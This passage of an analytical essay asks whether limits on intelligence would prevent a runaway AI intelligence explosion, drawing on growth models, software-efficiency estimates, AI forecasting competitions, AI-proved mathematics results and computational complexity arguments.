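With a ceiling of 1,000, the machine's intelligence would reach 31 in the fifth year, compared with 32 under unlimited growth, so an observer could hardly tell that a ceiling existed. By the tenth year the machine would be hundreds of times as intelligent as a human. This is what Yampolskiy had in mind, and on these assumptions he is right. With a ceiling of 4, growth starts at three quarters of the unlimited rate and has almost stopped by the fifth year.

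The table also depends on r, which we can't infer from the ceiling being distant. If unlimited growth took a century to double the machine's intelligence, every entry in the first column would be in centuries. The ceiling would still be at 1,000, but growth would be too slow for anyone to see an explosion.

Yampolskiy answered Walsh's argument from diminishing returns with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., whose sum has no upper bound but grows so slowly that it is only about 14 after a million terms. Reaching 100, the least that Walsh's "orders of magnitude" could mean, takes about 1.5 × 10^43 terms. If each term represents one improvement, a machine that made one every second would need 5 × 10^35 years. If it also worked faster in proportion to its intelligence, the wait would shorten by a factor of less than 100.

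Yampolskiy's second answer was that a system which keeps improving might make discoveries of growing importance, so its returns wouldn't diminish at all. That could produce an intelligence explosion. He called such discoveries "just as possible" as diminishing returns, but he offered no evidence that the two are equally likely, and he had written in a 2015 paper that diminishing returns set in quickly.

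## Whether the limits lie near human level: evidence since 2018

The gap of 25 orders of magnitude between the brain and the physical limits is a gap in computing speed, not in intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He relied on a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance. Thorstad added that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he found implausible.

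Thorstad was arguing about the rate of growth, but his point also affects the height of the ceiling. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing speed adds the same amount of intelligence. A one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could then be about 25 steps above the brain, and Lloyd's ultimate computer, which turns its whole mass into energy, could be about 35 steps above it. If each step added as much intelligence as a human has, the two ceilings would be at 26 and 36 times the human level. Both are within the range of 1 to 100 in which a ceiling could prevent Walsh's singularity. Even an ordinary-matter computer with the mass of the Earth would gain only another 25 steps, for a ceiling of 51. Walsh didn't make this argument, but it would have supported his case better than Dunbar's number because it derives a low ceiling from widely accepted physical limits.

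The trouble is that it depends on the choice of scale. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, and a lead of d points means that the stronger player should outscore the weaker by

10^(d/400) to 1

A lead of 400 Elo points gives odds of 10 to 1, 800 points gives 100 to 1, and 1,200 points gives 1,000 to 1. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and the odds of winning at chess and Go are such a measure. Linear growth in Elo ratings isn't good evidence of slow growth in intelligence, although a program with odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't obviously a thousand times as intelligent as its opponent.

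### How much better software could get

Better software could also get more intelligence out of the same hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a report for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that machines could at most learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficiently than the human brain. At the recent pace of AI progress, which they took to be roughly one order of magnitude a year, that amounts to 4 to 10 years of further improvement.

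They got this range by asking people with relevant expertise how a machine might learn better than a brain, and how large each gain could be. Better data, for example, might improve learning by a factor of 3 to 300, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm by a factor of 3 to 30. Multiplying the low guesses gave 4 orders of magnitude, and the high ones gave 12. They lowered the top to 10 because they might have counted some gains twice.

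A reader on LessWrong objected that nothing in the report justified the individual guesses. The reader asked why the brain's algorithm should have room for a thirtyfold improvement but not a three-hundredfold or three-millionfold one, when the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson largely agreed. He called the limits especially speculative and said it was fair to want a much wider range, which would put more probability on very dramatic intelligence explosions. He still thought the guesses contained some information, because the experts might have found no large improvements beyond the brain but instead found several.

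That seems right, but we can't tell from the estimate whether the ceiling is in Walsh's window. If intelligence rises in proportion to learning efficiency, the range puts the ceiling between 10,000 and 10 billion times the human level. If each tenfold gain in efficiency instead adds one human level of intelligence, the ceiling is between 5 and 11 times the human level.

The report also gives reasons why progress might slow before it reaches any limit. The pace depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress by self-improving software speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson thought r might already be below 1, and that it could well fall below 1 during 10 orders of magnitude of improvement. The report gives a probability of about 60% that self-improving software would compress more than three years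 of progress into one, but only about 20% for more than ten years.

### Forecasting

Limits on particular tasks are easier to investigate than a limit on intelligence in general. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people already perform close to the best possible level on many important tasks, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

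The mathematics of scoring shows why this could be true. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability p on the available information and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the squared term depends on the forecaster. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. A machine of any intelligence can therefore improve on that person's expected score by at most 0.01.

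But p depends on what the forecaster knows. If more research shows that half of these 70% events have a probability of 90% and the other half 50%, the best average score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. AI systems can do far more of this research than people can. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) described an agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company that makes the agent, thinks AI forecasters have not reached their limit because some of their faults look easy to fix. For instance, they can't always read web pages that people can.

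Recent competitions show AI catching up with the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
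| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant, though people took the top four individual places. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores on ForecastBench come from a single exercise in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't been updated since. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the professionals there were still competing in 2026.

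Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts parity, but we would also see parity if AI were on its way past the human level. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to distinguish a plateau from continued improvement.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a harder test, because a market price combines the knowledge of many traders. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, so they would have improved their scores by copying it. After a correction for the number of tests, none had beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of the superforecasters came closest, and both scored close to the market. This is only weak evidence of a ceiling, because every forecaster could see the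 price, and any that stayed close to it would have scored about the same as the market even if better forecasts were possible.

Some people say they have already found room for better forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reported that one company founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and that another founder's was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them. If they are right and it wasn't luck, forecasts can be much better than market prices. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so a few success stories are weaker evidence than a test that reports every entrant's results. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, though it looks much less likely to keep holding than it did in mid-2025.

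### Mathematics

People turned out to be far below the limit of mathematical ability. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the best AI systems as superhuman at solving open problems. A few years earlier, people mocked such systems because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In mid-2025 they matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

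The largest single set of results came from OpenAI on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them. The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly doing more than searching for counterexamples. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

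Speed and low cost explain part of this, and Walsh had argued that faster thinking isn't better thinking. But at least one of the proofs seems to contain ideas that people had missed. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In her first reaction to the AI proof, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), she described its central construction as completely new and bizarre. She still thought a more natural proof might exist.

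These results rule out a ceiling at the human level in mathematics, but they don't show how far above that level the ceiling is. A ceiling at 50 times the human level would fit both Walsh's argument and the evidence. OpenAI's model produced no published result for about nine in ten of the problems, and nobody knows how many of those a better model could solve.

Chance matters more in forecasting than in mathematics, since even a perfect forecaster gets a bad score when something unlikely happens, while a correct proof stays correct. Designing better machines, the task that matters most for the singularity, probably has something of both. An AI can prove that an algorithm is fast, but it usually has to train a new model to find out how well the model works. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies here. If a machine can speed up nine tenths of the work without limit but can't speed up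 the remaining tenth, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. This would slow down self-improvement, but it wouldn't by itself limit how intelligent the machines could eventually become.

### Proved limits and presumed limits

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has strengthened Walsh's argument from computational complexity in one respect, by making his point about approximate solutions much more precise. Aaronson explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If some of those problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, then no efficient program can guarantee a better approximation, whether a human or a machine writes it.

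One well-studied problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always finds a division with at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and guaranteeing 88% on every network is now known to be NP-hard. This limit on machine intelligence is real but not very damaging, because a perfect division would have at most about 14% more links than the algorithm's, so a machine that could break the limit would gain little on this problem. The limit also concerns guarantees for every possible network, and a program can do better than 88% on many of the networks that arise in practice.

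On the same day, OpenAI's results overturned a limit that experts had only presumed. Since the 1960s, nobody had found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, and many computer scientists thought this was the best possible. The new algorithm takes about

n (log n)^0.9999999999999

steps, give or take a few nines. The saving is extremely small. Ignoring other costs, the logarithm of n would need about three trillion digits before the new algorithm halved the number of steps. Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical use for it. So the experts were wrong about where the limit was, but they weren't wrong by an amount that would matter to a working computer.

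Experts were also wrong about the unitary synthesis problem, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The problem is whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult a suitable oracle, a black box that answers questions about ordinary data. Most expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. Using this result would still require an efficient way to build the oracle. These cases are a reason to be careful about limits that rest on expert opinion. Walsh's emergent limit on intelligence has less support than any of the limits in these cases, because specialists had spent years trying to get past those.

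### Whether hard problems keep machines weak

The writer Gwern Branwen examined the broader argument from complexity in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. According to this argument, most important tasks are computationally very hard, so a better machine can solve only slightly larger problems than people can. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term effects. Branwen replied that each of these steps is questionable or false.

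His best evidence comes from the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Chess and Go are also extremely hard in general, yet machines play both far better than people do. A machine can also change the task, as when a warehouse robot with poor vision follows lines painted on the floor.

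Branwen's reply works well against the claim that complexity will keep AI weak. Walsh denied only that machines would run away, and for that question the more relevant part of Branwen's essay concerns an argument by the writer Ramez Naam, who suggested that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. In one version of Naam's model, a designer with an intelligence of 1 can build a machine with an intelligence of 2. A machine with an intelligence of I can then build one with an intelligence of

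2√I

The series starts at 1, continues 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never exceeds 4. Self-improvement stalls inside Walsh's window even without a physical limit.

Branwen objected that Naam had assumed a fixed amount of computing power, when a capable machine could acquire more. If the machines had 100 times as much computing power for design, and this made them 100 times as productive, the formula would become 2√(100I) and the series would level off at 400, well above the window. With a ten-thousandfold increase it would level off at 40,000. In this model, machines that kept acquiring computing power could keep raising this level until they reached the physical limits.
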